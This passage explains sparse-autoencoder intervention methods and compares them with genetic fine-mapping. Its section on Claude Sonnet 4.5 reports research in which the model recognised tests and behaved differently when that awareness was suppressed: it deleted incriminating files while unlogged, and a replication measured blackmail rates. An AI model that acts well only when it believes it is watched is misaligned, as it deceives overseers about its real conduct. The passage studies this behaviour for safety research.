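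attribution = average over the prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call this quantity the intervention attribution.

If the score rises by 0.1 for each unit along d, the formula gives −0.3 for the zero ablation in the table, −0.25 for the mean ablation and −0.2 for the patch. Estimating the effect of another latent takes only another dot product. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, one forward and one backward pass can therefore replace 16,384 separate ablations. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, so it is reliable for small edits and may fail for large ones.

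### What observed activations leave open

Suppose two activations, A and B, are equal on every prompt, and the network's output equals B. Regressing the output on A gives a slope of 1, so the regression predicts that raising A by 1 will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the network uses only B.

If features A and B are equal on every prompt, more prompts like these would not reveal a mistake about which one affects the output. The data would fit equally well whether the network's output was A, B or 10A − 9B. Raising A alone by 1 would separate these cases, because the output would change by 1, 0 or 10 respectively.

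Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each prompt's activations form a point, and the differences between points give the directions in which the data vary. If an edit moves the activations in a direction that no combination of those differences can produce, the data cannot determine the edit's effect. One can add a term to the output function that is zero at every observed point and rises or falls along the new direction. This term leaves every correlation, probe coefficient and significance test unchanged, but it can give the edit's effect any value, positive or negative.

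The proof covers any statistic computed only from activations and outputs, including PIPs and knockoff scores. Assumptions about the output function can narrow the range, as SuSiE's do, but SuSiE still cannot separate two exact copies.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a median of more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length fell outside the range of the data in every model. Each group they analysed had at most eleven prompts, so the differences within a group covered at most ten dimensions. Each additional prompt would add at most one dimension. Excluding the first token, a ten-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 9 × 2,304 = 20,736 activations at one layer, so covering every direction would take at least 20,737 prompts.

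### Why a probe and an edit disagree

Once researchers have the gradient, they can also work out why a probe's prediction differs from the attribution. Guo and colleagues show that the difference is always the sum of three parts and give a small example of each. The last column below adds the average effect of the whole edit, which follows directly from each output function.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Effect of the whole edit |
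|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A and B, always equal | B | Raise A by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the x³ example, the disagreement comes from curvature. The probe fits a line with slope 1 through the two observed points, but the curve has slope 3 at both.

The two copies are an example of omitted-variable bias. A and B rise together in the data, so the probe's estimate for A includes B's effect, but the edit changes only A. The same problem arises when a latent is active at several tokens and the probe covers only one of them.

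With ablation, the size of the edit also varies from prompt to prompt. In the last example, ablation changes x by −2 where the output is sensitive to x and leaves x unchanged where it is not. The probe does not capture this pattern because it multiplies an average slope by an average edit. Steering avoids the problem because it makes the same edit on every prompt. The pattern matters most for latents that are rarely active. Guo and colleagues found that it contributed more to the attribution than the average edit did for 17 to 52% of the latents they ablated, depending on the model.

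The last example also shows that attribution can be wrong. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts, but the attribution is twice as large because the gradient only gives the slope at x = 2, and the curve flattens on the way to 0. We therefore have to make real edits to find out whether gradients or probes predict their effects better.

### Testing probes and gradients on four models

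Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages and occupations, giving antonyms, adding and subtracting, and working out which of two people received an object. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The score was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations for each task.

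They compared prompts only with others of the same task, answer and length. Without that grouping, a probe would mostly have detected differences between answers and between prompt lengths, which made up 63 to 82% of the typical pooled coefficient.

They used FDFI to choose latents from the data alone. FDFI transforms correlated latents into uncorrelated ones, then scores how much each original latent helps predict the outcome. Like fine-mapping, it allows for correlation between candidates. For each chosen latent, they fitted a probe to the last token of the prompt and compared the probe's coefficient, the predicted effect of one unit of steering, with the attribution for the same edit.

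The median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient was 4.6% in GPT-2, 3.2% in Gemma-2-2B, 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 3.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Noisy coefficients would also produce low ratios, so Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise alone. The simulations gave typical ratios of 6.7 to 22.6%, and none of the 20,000 run for each model gave a median as low as the observed one. The evidence was weaker for individual latents, with a statistically clear gap for 227 of 756.

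They then steered the models with the latents that had the largest probe coefficients. For small steps, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution was expected to pass this test, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, so the result mainly confirms how far the probe coefficients were from the measured effects.

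Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole contribution. When ablating a single latent changed the score, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe did worse largely because it predicts no change when a latent is inactive at the last token, which Guo and colleagues counted as an error. Probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt nearly always predict a change, but they still overstated the effects several times over. In some models, the gradient predicted the direction of effects better than their size. Its predictions had an average correlation with the measured effects of 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

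A latent with a strong statistical signal can have a weak effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Of the 39 latents that FDFI selected for this task, ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, under a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI on the task, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

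### Large steps and sets of latents

The attribution becomes less useful as steering gets stronger. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect per unit, across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

| Size of the push | Attribution | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
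| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At five times the maximum, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of the latents that FDFI selected. It was still closer to the actual effect than the probe coefficient at least 95% of the time, mainly because the coefficient was so inaccurate. Researchers sometimes steer much harder than this. Galeone and colleagues, for example, tested a latent at up to fifty times its strength. In that range, running the model is the only dependable way to find the effect.

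Guo and colleagues also ablated sets of up to ten latents on prompts they had not used to choose the sets. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. The comparison favours attribution, because that method was used to search for the set with the largest predicted effect on the same score that the experiment measured. A large effect is also not always the effect a researcher wants.

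Attribution beat FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets changed the score more on average, by about 0.72 standard deviations compared with 0.51. Across all the models, the difference between the two methods could have been due to the choice of tasks. So a statistical method that accounts for correlation can find groups of latents that matter, even though its scores are a poor guide to which single latent matters most or how large that latent's effect will be.

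### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An intervention on a suspected cause needs a control, because a large enough change to a network's activations in almost any direction will change its behaviour. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. The model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them, and it misbehaved in none. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for contrasting sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and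 one introducing a real one. The researchers then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

All 14 edits made the model mention its suspicions less often. Some also made it misbehave, with the highest rates at 8 to 9% of scenarios and most of the others at 1 to 5% or zero. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour.

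The control makes it unlikely that just any push of that size would make the model misbehave, but ten features are a small sample. If 26% of random features could cause misbehaviour, a random set of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time. The control also matched the SAE features in length but not the four contrast vectors, which the researchers scaled differently.

The control also does not show that the vectors represent only awareness of being tested. A vector could combine that awareness with a direction for ethical behaviour, and removing both would produce the same result. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrasting sentences nor the texts that activate the features concern good or bad conduct, but it could not rule it out. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that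 the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

Contrast vectors built from unrelated sentences would be a stricter control than random SAE features, because they are made in the same way as the vectors being tested. gentic.news reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute replicated Anthropic's later work using the open model GLM-5, unrelated contrast vectors changed the rate of blackmail as much as the targeted ones did. Random SAE features may therefore be too weak a control, at least for vectors of this kind.

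The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also varied between tests. The same kind of steering raised misbehaviour by at most a few percentage points in scenarios about sabotaging research, and not at all in scenarios about financial crime. On the original 100 scenarios, the steered model never misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%).

Steering shows that a feature can affect behaviour, but the feature may have little effect without steering. Anthropic used correlation to check this, testing whether four of the features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features predicted misalignment only weakly, and Anthropic concluded that they explain a small part of the variation.

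A weakly correlated feature can still have a large effect. If a feature were equally active in every scenario and kept the model honest in all of them, it would predict no differences between responses, but removing it would change many responses. Similarly, a genetic association study cannot detect the effect of a variant that everyone carries.

Even a well-established effect can be hard to interpret. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. This may mean that the model is less careful with real users than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, and it would do that with real users too.

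### Compared with genetics

Two genetic variants in perfect linkage disequilibrium (LD) are like A and B. Claussnitzer and colleagues isolated the effect of one variant in strong LD with others by editing it alone, but they did this only in cells, so they could not show whether a person would gain weight. In a neural network, researchers can edit the system they want to understand and measure its behaviour directly, then undo the edit and try another.

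The more strongly two candidate features are correlated, the more prompts fine-mapping needs to separate them. Ablating each in turn on a single prompt measures its effect on that prompt without sampling error, however correlated the two are. Computing time is seldom an obstacle at this scale. None of Guo and colleagues' analyses took more than about two hours of GPU time per model.

Ablation and patching provide evidence beyond statistical inference, but some questions still need statistical inference. The effect of an edit may differ in size or direction from one prompt to the next, so a claim about a model's general behaviour depends on how researchers sampled the prompts. Researchers also need some way to decide which latents are worth editing, because there are thousands of them and far more combinations.

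## When do interventions give a wrong answer?

An edit shows what the edited network does, but researchers usually want to know how the unedited network works. Removing a feature that causes a behaviour may leave the behaviour unchanged, because another component does the same job. An edit can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the unedited network never uses.

### When either of two features is enough

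Suppose a model refuses a request if latent A or latent B is active, and a harmful prompt activates both. A might respond to the word "bomb" and B to threats in general. Ablating either latent alone doesn't stop the refusal, because the other still triggers it. The table compares this model with one that refuses only when both latents are active, as in the earlier example with latents for danger and for a request.

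| Prompt and edit | Either latent is enough | Both latents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, remove A | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmful, remove B | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmful, remove both | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless, no edit | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless, switch on A | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless, switch on B | Refuses | Complies |
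| Harmless, switch on both | Refuses | Refuses |

Someone who ablated one latent at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the first model. Patching one latent at a time has the same problem, but only in one direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls patching corrupted activations into a clean run "noising" and patching clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising". Noising finds A and B only in the second model, and denoising finds them only in the first.

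Gradients can also miss redundant causes. Suppose the first model's refusal score is A + B, capped at 1, and both latents have a strength of 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either latent doesn't change the score, and both attributions are zero. If the second model's score is A × B, the attribution for removing each latent is −1. These add up to −2, but removing both latents lowers the score by only 1.

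Redundancy also affects the search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. Some search methods delete connections one at a time and keep only those whose deletion harms the behaviour. In the first model, a search that tries A first deletes it and keeps B, which has become essential, while a search that tries B first keeps A.

Finding a different circuit is weak evidence of a different mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of this in five Pythia models, which had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Connections found with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections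 shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

### What a credible set would mean

If A and B are active on exactly the same prompts, SuSiE will put them in one credible set, each with a posterior inclusion probability of 0.5. Geneticists would normally take this to mean that one is causal and the other only correlates with it. That is false in the first model, because either latent can produce the refusal by itself. A researcher who checked the set by ablating A alone and then B alone would see no change either time, and might discard a correct finding as a false positive.

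Prompts on which A and B differ would help, but a linear method could still miss the redundancy. Suppose each latent is active on half the prompts and their correlation is below 1. A linear regression then gives each latent an effect of 0.5 in both models, so the coefficients cannot show whether a model needs one latent or both. Adding an A × B term to the regression could distinguish the two cases, because its coefficient is −1 in the first model and +1 in the second. Standard SuSiE includes no such term unless the researcher adds it as another variable.

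### Self-repair

In the first model, both latents are already active before the ablation, but a backup in a trained network may do little until another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups.

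To measure self-repair, researchers compare a component's direct effect with the total effect of removing it. If an attention head directly adds 2 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in several models. For Pythia-1B, it used a million tokens of ordinary text and averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the network made up some of the lost effect, but not all of it.

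Even heads in the last layer showed some repair, although no attention or MLP layer follows them. The final normalisation still comes after them, and it rescales the whole activation vector. If removing a head shortens the vector, this step enlarges everything that remains.

In the example, 0.5 correctly describes what would happen without the head, but it greatly understates what the head normally contributes. Researchers can measure the normal contribution by holding all later components at their original values during the ablation. Both studies predate current models, which may repair themselves more or less than the older ones.

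### Single-token latents

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, ablated SAE latents that each correspond to one word, such as "Manhattan", so it is clear which output to check. It subtracted a latent's contribution wherever the latent was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. Repeating this at every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE gave 208 layer conditions. In 178 of them, ablating these latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength did.

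They also checked whether the word kept its rank among all possible words, by converting the activations at the edited layer into word scores without running the later layers. A latent counted as recovered if its word's average rank was no more than twice its old value, so a fall from 400th to 800th place would still qualify. With GemmaScope, a family of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, 62 to 71% of latents recovered in the two Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B. With LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, 96 to 98% recovered.

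This recovery differs from the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found, because the researchers measure the rank before any later layer runs. The recovery suggests that other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE misses, already supported the same word. A word can also keep its rank while its score falls. In a check of 2,872 LlamaScope latents, ablation lowered the word's final logit for 88% of them.

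Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between the families mainly to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and the other SAEs only on GPT-2 and Gemma models. The difference could therefore come from the language models instead.

An intervention can also miss a latent's effect if the score doesn't measure that effect. A latent for "Manhattan" is active on that word, but the "Manhattan" logit at that position measures how strongly the model predicts "Manhattan" as the next word. Ablating the latent could badly damage the model's processing of the sentence without changing that logit much.

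### Edits outside the normal range

Some edits create activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

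Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including SAE reconstruction, shift the activations of real models away from their normal distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. The researchers call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, because the intervention may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Zero and mean ablation can disagree when one of them sets an activation to a value it never normally takes. Suppose an attention head's output x always lies between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, and a later neuron computes ReLU(5 − x). The neuron outputs 0 on every normal prompt. Zero ablation raises its output to 5, which may change the model's output a great deal, while mean ablation leaves it at 0. The head would look important under zero ablation even if the model made no use of its variation. Mean ablation is riskier for a latent that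 is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, because the mean, 5, never occurs, while 0 is a normal value.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a score from an intervention experiment holds only for a stated set of inputs and interventions. One example swaps each internal variable between two runs with some probability. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim being tested, even if the researcher reports the result under the same name.

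One safeguard is to measure how far an edited activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers during training. It flags patched activations that are far from normal and labels them pernicious if the patch has a sizeable effect. But a patch that works by the network's usual route can also have a sizeable effect.

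Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above its highest input on any test prompt, so it stayed off unless an edit pushed the activations further. Liu and Chen ran each edit with the pathways enabled and disabled to find which successful edits depended on them.

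Each detector's score was how often it ranked a successful edit that depended on a planted pathway above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation scored only 0.21 to 0.46, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than other successful edits were.

Liu and Chen's own detector does better by using later layers. It restricts each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

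In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, the edits had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal, and about 30% of those that still succeeded depended on out-of-range neurons. All these figures could be too low, because the detector often misses unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

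### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching along a single direction is the most disputed intervention. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can produce that output even when the network does not normally use the direction.

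Their smallest example has three hidden units. The network copies its input x to the first and third units and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second unit's value plus the third's, so the output equals x. The first unit is a bystander because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could change the output but never varies.

With an input of 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first and second units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds 2 to both units, even though the runs differ along this direction only because of the first. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, from 2 × 2 + 1. The mixed direction perfectly correlates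 with and controls the output, yet on normal inputs the signal passes through the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. In one of their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Patching all its hidden activations strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching one learned direction in the same MLP weakened it by 46.7%.

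The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of them cannot affect the output. After the researchers removed the part of the learned direction in those dimensions, patching along the rest weakened the preference by only 13.5%. They concluded that the learned direction relies on a disconnected part to activate a dormant one, as in the small network.

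Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test also rejects good directions. They apply it to the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Without the part that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length one. The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the genuine direction looks worse on the test than the illusory one. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which implies rescaling it to length one. Both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both give 5. The test therefore fails to tell the genuine direction from the illusory one, with or without rescaling. It may work better in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead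 of one, but the small network provides no evidence of that.

The two groups also disagree about how to score the GPT-2 result. The learned MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components share the task, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer on its own. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may work only for that pair.

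Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch along a learned direction does not prove that the network normally uses that direction. Wu and colleagues showed that removing the disconnected part does not reliably find the misleading cases. They also reject the word "illusion" because they regard the effect of such a patch as a real fact about the network. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes can give the mixed direction the role of the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

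In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the entire activation vector at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction scored 46.7% and the whole vector scored −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

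Across six small models, directions trained with the usual objective had significantly larger effects than whole-vector patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. That objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

One example is a film review containing the verb "cherished". Patching the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the change that came from replacing the entire review. Patching only the learned direction produced 86%, but this fell to 9% when the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed. Most of the direction's effect therefore came from changing where the model attended.

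This comparison can miss misleading directions and flag ones that the model may use. In the three-unit network, patching the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole vector, so the comparison would not flag it. Another learned direction, in GPT-2's main activation stream, had a larger effect than the whole vector there (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the model uses it. A larger effect than the whole vector's should therefore not be treated as stronger evidence for a direction, but it does not show that the direction is wrong.

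### Double knockouts and double ablations

Redundancy can mislead geneticists in the same way when they disable a gene to find out what it does. Many organisms have pairs of similar genes that arose by gene duplication, and losing one may have no visible effect because the other performs the same function. Cells can also respond to the loss of a gene by making related genes more active. This resembles self-repair in neural networks, although a network compensates within a single run, with no change to its weights.

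A double knockout disables two genes at once. Suppose yeast cells without one gene grow at 90% of the normal rate and cells without another grow at 80%. If the genes act independently, cells without either should grow at about 72%. Growth of only 30% would suggest that each gene partly compensates for the loss of the other. Growth of 80% would suggest that they work in the same pathway, where losing a second step does little further harm. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which cells survive the loss of either gene but not both. Some cancer drugs exploit this by blocking a repair protein called PARP, which tumour cells without a working *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* gene need to survive.

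The corresponding calculation for a network is

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B.

If refusing scores 1 and complying scores 0, the interaction is −1 when either latent is enough for refusal, +1 when both are necessary, and 0 when their effects add. A double ablation can therefore distinguish "either is enough" from "both are necessary" even when A and B are active on the same prompts, so that no regression could separate them.

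Testing every pair of latents takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 latents form 499,500 pairs. It can also miss redundancy among three or more latents. If any one of three latents is enough to cause a refusal, the model still refuses after two of them are ablated. Researchers can reduce the work by testing combinations within a credible set, because latents that are redundant on ordinary prompts are often active together. A set of five latents has only 31 combinations to ablate, including the single latents.

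A backup component that stays inactive until a primary component fails will not correlate with the behaviour, so a credible set is unlikely to contain it. To find it, researchers can ablate the primary component, record which later components change, and then ablate those too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, disrupts four, six or all eight attention heads in a layer together so that heads in the group cannot compensate for each other.

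Ablating a larger group of features removes more backups, but it also tends to push the activations further from their normal range. A change in behaviour is then harder to interpret, unless researchers also ablate control groups of the same size and similar strength and find that the behaviour persists.

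## What if the behaviour comes from many small contributions?

When two latents are redundant, either can produce a behaviour by itself. A behaviour can also come from hundreds of latents that each contribute a little, so changing any one of them makes hardly any difference. Most human traits are similarly influenced by many genetic variants with small effects, and geneticists had to adapt fine-mapping to account for this.

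### Polygenic traits and the omnigenic hypothesis

A trait is monogenic if a single gene determines it, as with cystic fibrosis, and polygenic if many genes contribute. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many genes with small effects would together produce the smooth, bell-shaped spread of a trait such as height. For most of the next century nobody knew how many genes to expect. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites a 1999 analysis of autism that predicted 15 or more contributing places in the genome, which seemed strikingly high at the time.

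Boyle and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 genetic variants affect height. A large association study had found 697 significant places in the genome, but together these explained only 16% of the variation in height. Most of the remaining inherited variation comes from variants whose effects are too small to reach significance. The median variant is associated with a difference of 0.14 mm, about a tenth of the median for the significant ones, and many variants show even that difference only because they tend to be inherited together with a causal one.

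Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain such numbers. In this model, a few "core" genes affect the trait directly. The other genes active in the same cells are "peripheral", but gene regulation is so interconnected that a change in almost any of them slightly alters the activity of the core genes. Peripheral genes are so numerous that they account for most of the inherited variation. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned this idea into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

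The model is hard to test on a disease whose core genes are unknown. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, therefore studied blood levels of three well-understood molecules (urate, testosterone and the growth factor IGF-1) in about 300,000 people. Six of the ten strongest associations with urate were close to genes that move urate between blood and urine in the kidneys. Yet apart from one variant with a large effect on urate, the leading pathways explained only about 10% of the heritability due to the measured variants. The rest came from around 10,000 variants per trait. A trait can thus have a short, understandable list of causes alongside a much larger background of other variants. The study did not test whether this background acts through the core genes, because suitable data did not exist.

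### One strong latent or a hundred weak ones

Fine-mapping methods assume that few variables are causal partly because correlated data often can't rule out that many are. Suppose A affects refusal with an effect of 0.2, and B has no effect but has a correlation of 0.95 with A. A model in which A and B each have an effect of 0.1 makes nearly the same predictions, and data from 1,000 prompts would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the true model. SuSiE favours the simpler explanation because it assumes there are only a few effects and that each belongs to exactly one variable.

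This assumption causes trouble when the effects are spread out. One latent with an effect of 0.2 explains the same share of the variation in the behaviour as 100 independent latents with effects of 0.02 each, because independent effects contribute in proportion to their squares.

| | One latent | 100 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Variation explained in total | 0.2² = 4% | 100 × 0.02² = 4% |
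| Expected z-score of each at 1,000 prompts | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Bayes factor at that z-score | 47 million | 0.19 |
| Prompts needed for an expected z-score of 6.3 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Noise alone gives z-scores a standard deviation of 1, so an expected value of 0.63 is far too small to detect. The Bayes factor of 0.19 is slight evidence against an effect. It is that low partly because the calculation uses the same prior as before, which suits effects of around 0.2, but a prior suited to effects of 0.02 would raise it only to 0.9. The z-score grows with the square root of the number of prompts, so an effect ten times smaller needs 100 times as many prompts to reach the same z-score.

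SuSiE would probably report no credible sets for the 100 latents, but it can report a false one for a bystander that has no effect of its own. If the bystander has a correlation of 0.05 with each latent, it picks up a little of every effect, and its total association is 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1, five times that of any real cause. At 4,000 prompts, its expected z-score is 6.3, compared with 1.3 for each real cause, so SuSiE would confidently select the bystander.

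### Adding a background of tiny effects

Something similar seems to happen in genetics. In the UK Biobank comparison described earlier, more of SuSiE's confident findings failed to replicate than its PIPs implied. In simulations, Cui and colleagues found that false positives correlated more strongly than true positives with the combined effect of the many weak variants.

Their solution was to add the weak effects to the model:

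y = X(β + α) + e.

As in SuSiE, β contains a few large effects and e is the noise. The new term α gives every variable its own small effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². SuSiE-inf, named after Fisher's "infinitesimal" model, estimates τ² from the data and then looks for effects that stand out from these small ones. FINEMAP-inf adds the same term to FINEMAP.

The background acts as a second source of noise. One can rewrite correlated variables as uncorrelated combinations, each with its own variance λ. SuSiE gives every combination noise of variance σ², and SuSiE-inf increases this to σ² + nλτ², where n is the number of samples. The extra noise is largest where many variables rise and fall together, so an association there is treated as weaker evidence. In the example with 4,000 prompts, setting τ to 0.02 lowers the bystander's expected z-score from 6.3 to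 about 1.7. SuSiE-inf still would not find the 100 real causes, but it would be much less likely to report the bystander as a cause.

On the ten UK Biobank traits, SuSiE-inf's confident findings replicated more often than SuSiE's, though less often than in ideal simulations. Variants that only SuSiE-inf gave a high PIP were 58% more enriched in functionally important DNA than variants that only SuSiE gave a high PIP. The corresponding 38% gain for FINEMAP-inf could have been due to chance. SuSiE-inf also reported 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE.

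Cui and colleagues then used the estimated effects to predict traits in six groups of people who were not in the original analysis. On average, the new methods explained nearly ten times as much variation beyond that explained by age, sex and similar information as the old methods did. Because these predictions used only the large effects β, the gain suggests that the new methods estimate those effects better. However, SuSiE-inf was less well calibrated than SuSiE in simulations that left differences in ancestry uncorrected.

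A single normal distribution suits a background of effects that are all tiny, but some traits also have moderate effects, which are too weak to locate but too strong to count as background. Stephens Lab illustrates this with simulated data on 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, with three large effects, five moderate ones and 15 small ones. *SuSiE 2.0* introduces a version called SuSiE-ash for such cases. It cut the false discovery rate by a factor of 1.5 to 3 against complex polygenic backgrounds without losing power. According to Stephens Lab's *News and Updates*, its calibration falls between that of SuSiE and the more conservative SuSiE-inf.

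### What a credible set means with a background

An ordinary credible set gives little information if every variable has a non-zero effect. In SuSiE-inf, the set should instead contain a variable whose effect is large compared with the many small background effects. A latent outside every set may still contribute, so the analysis would not be shown wrong if ablating that latent changed the output.

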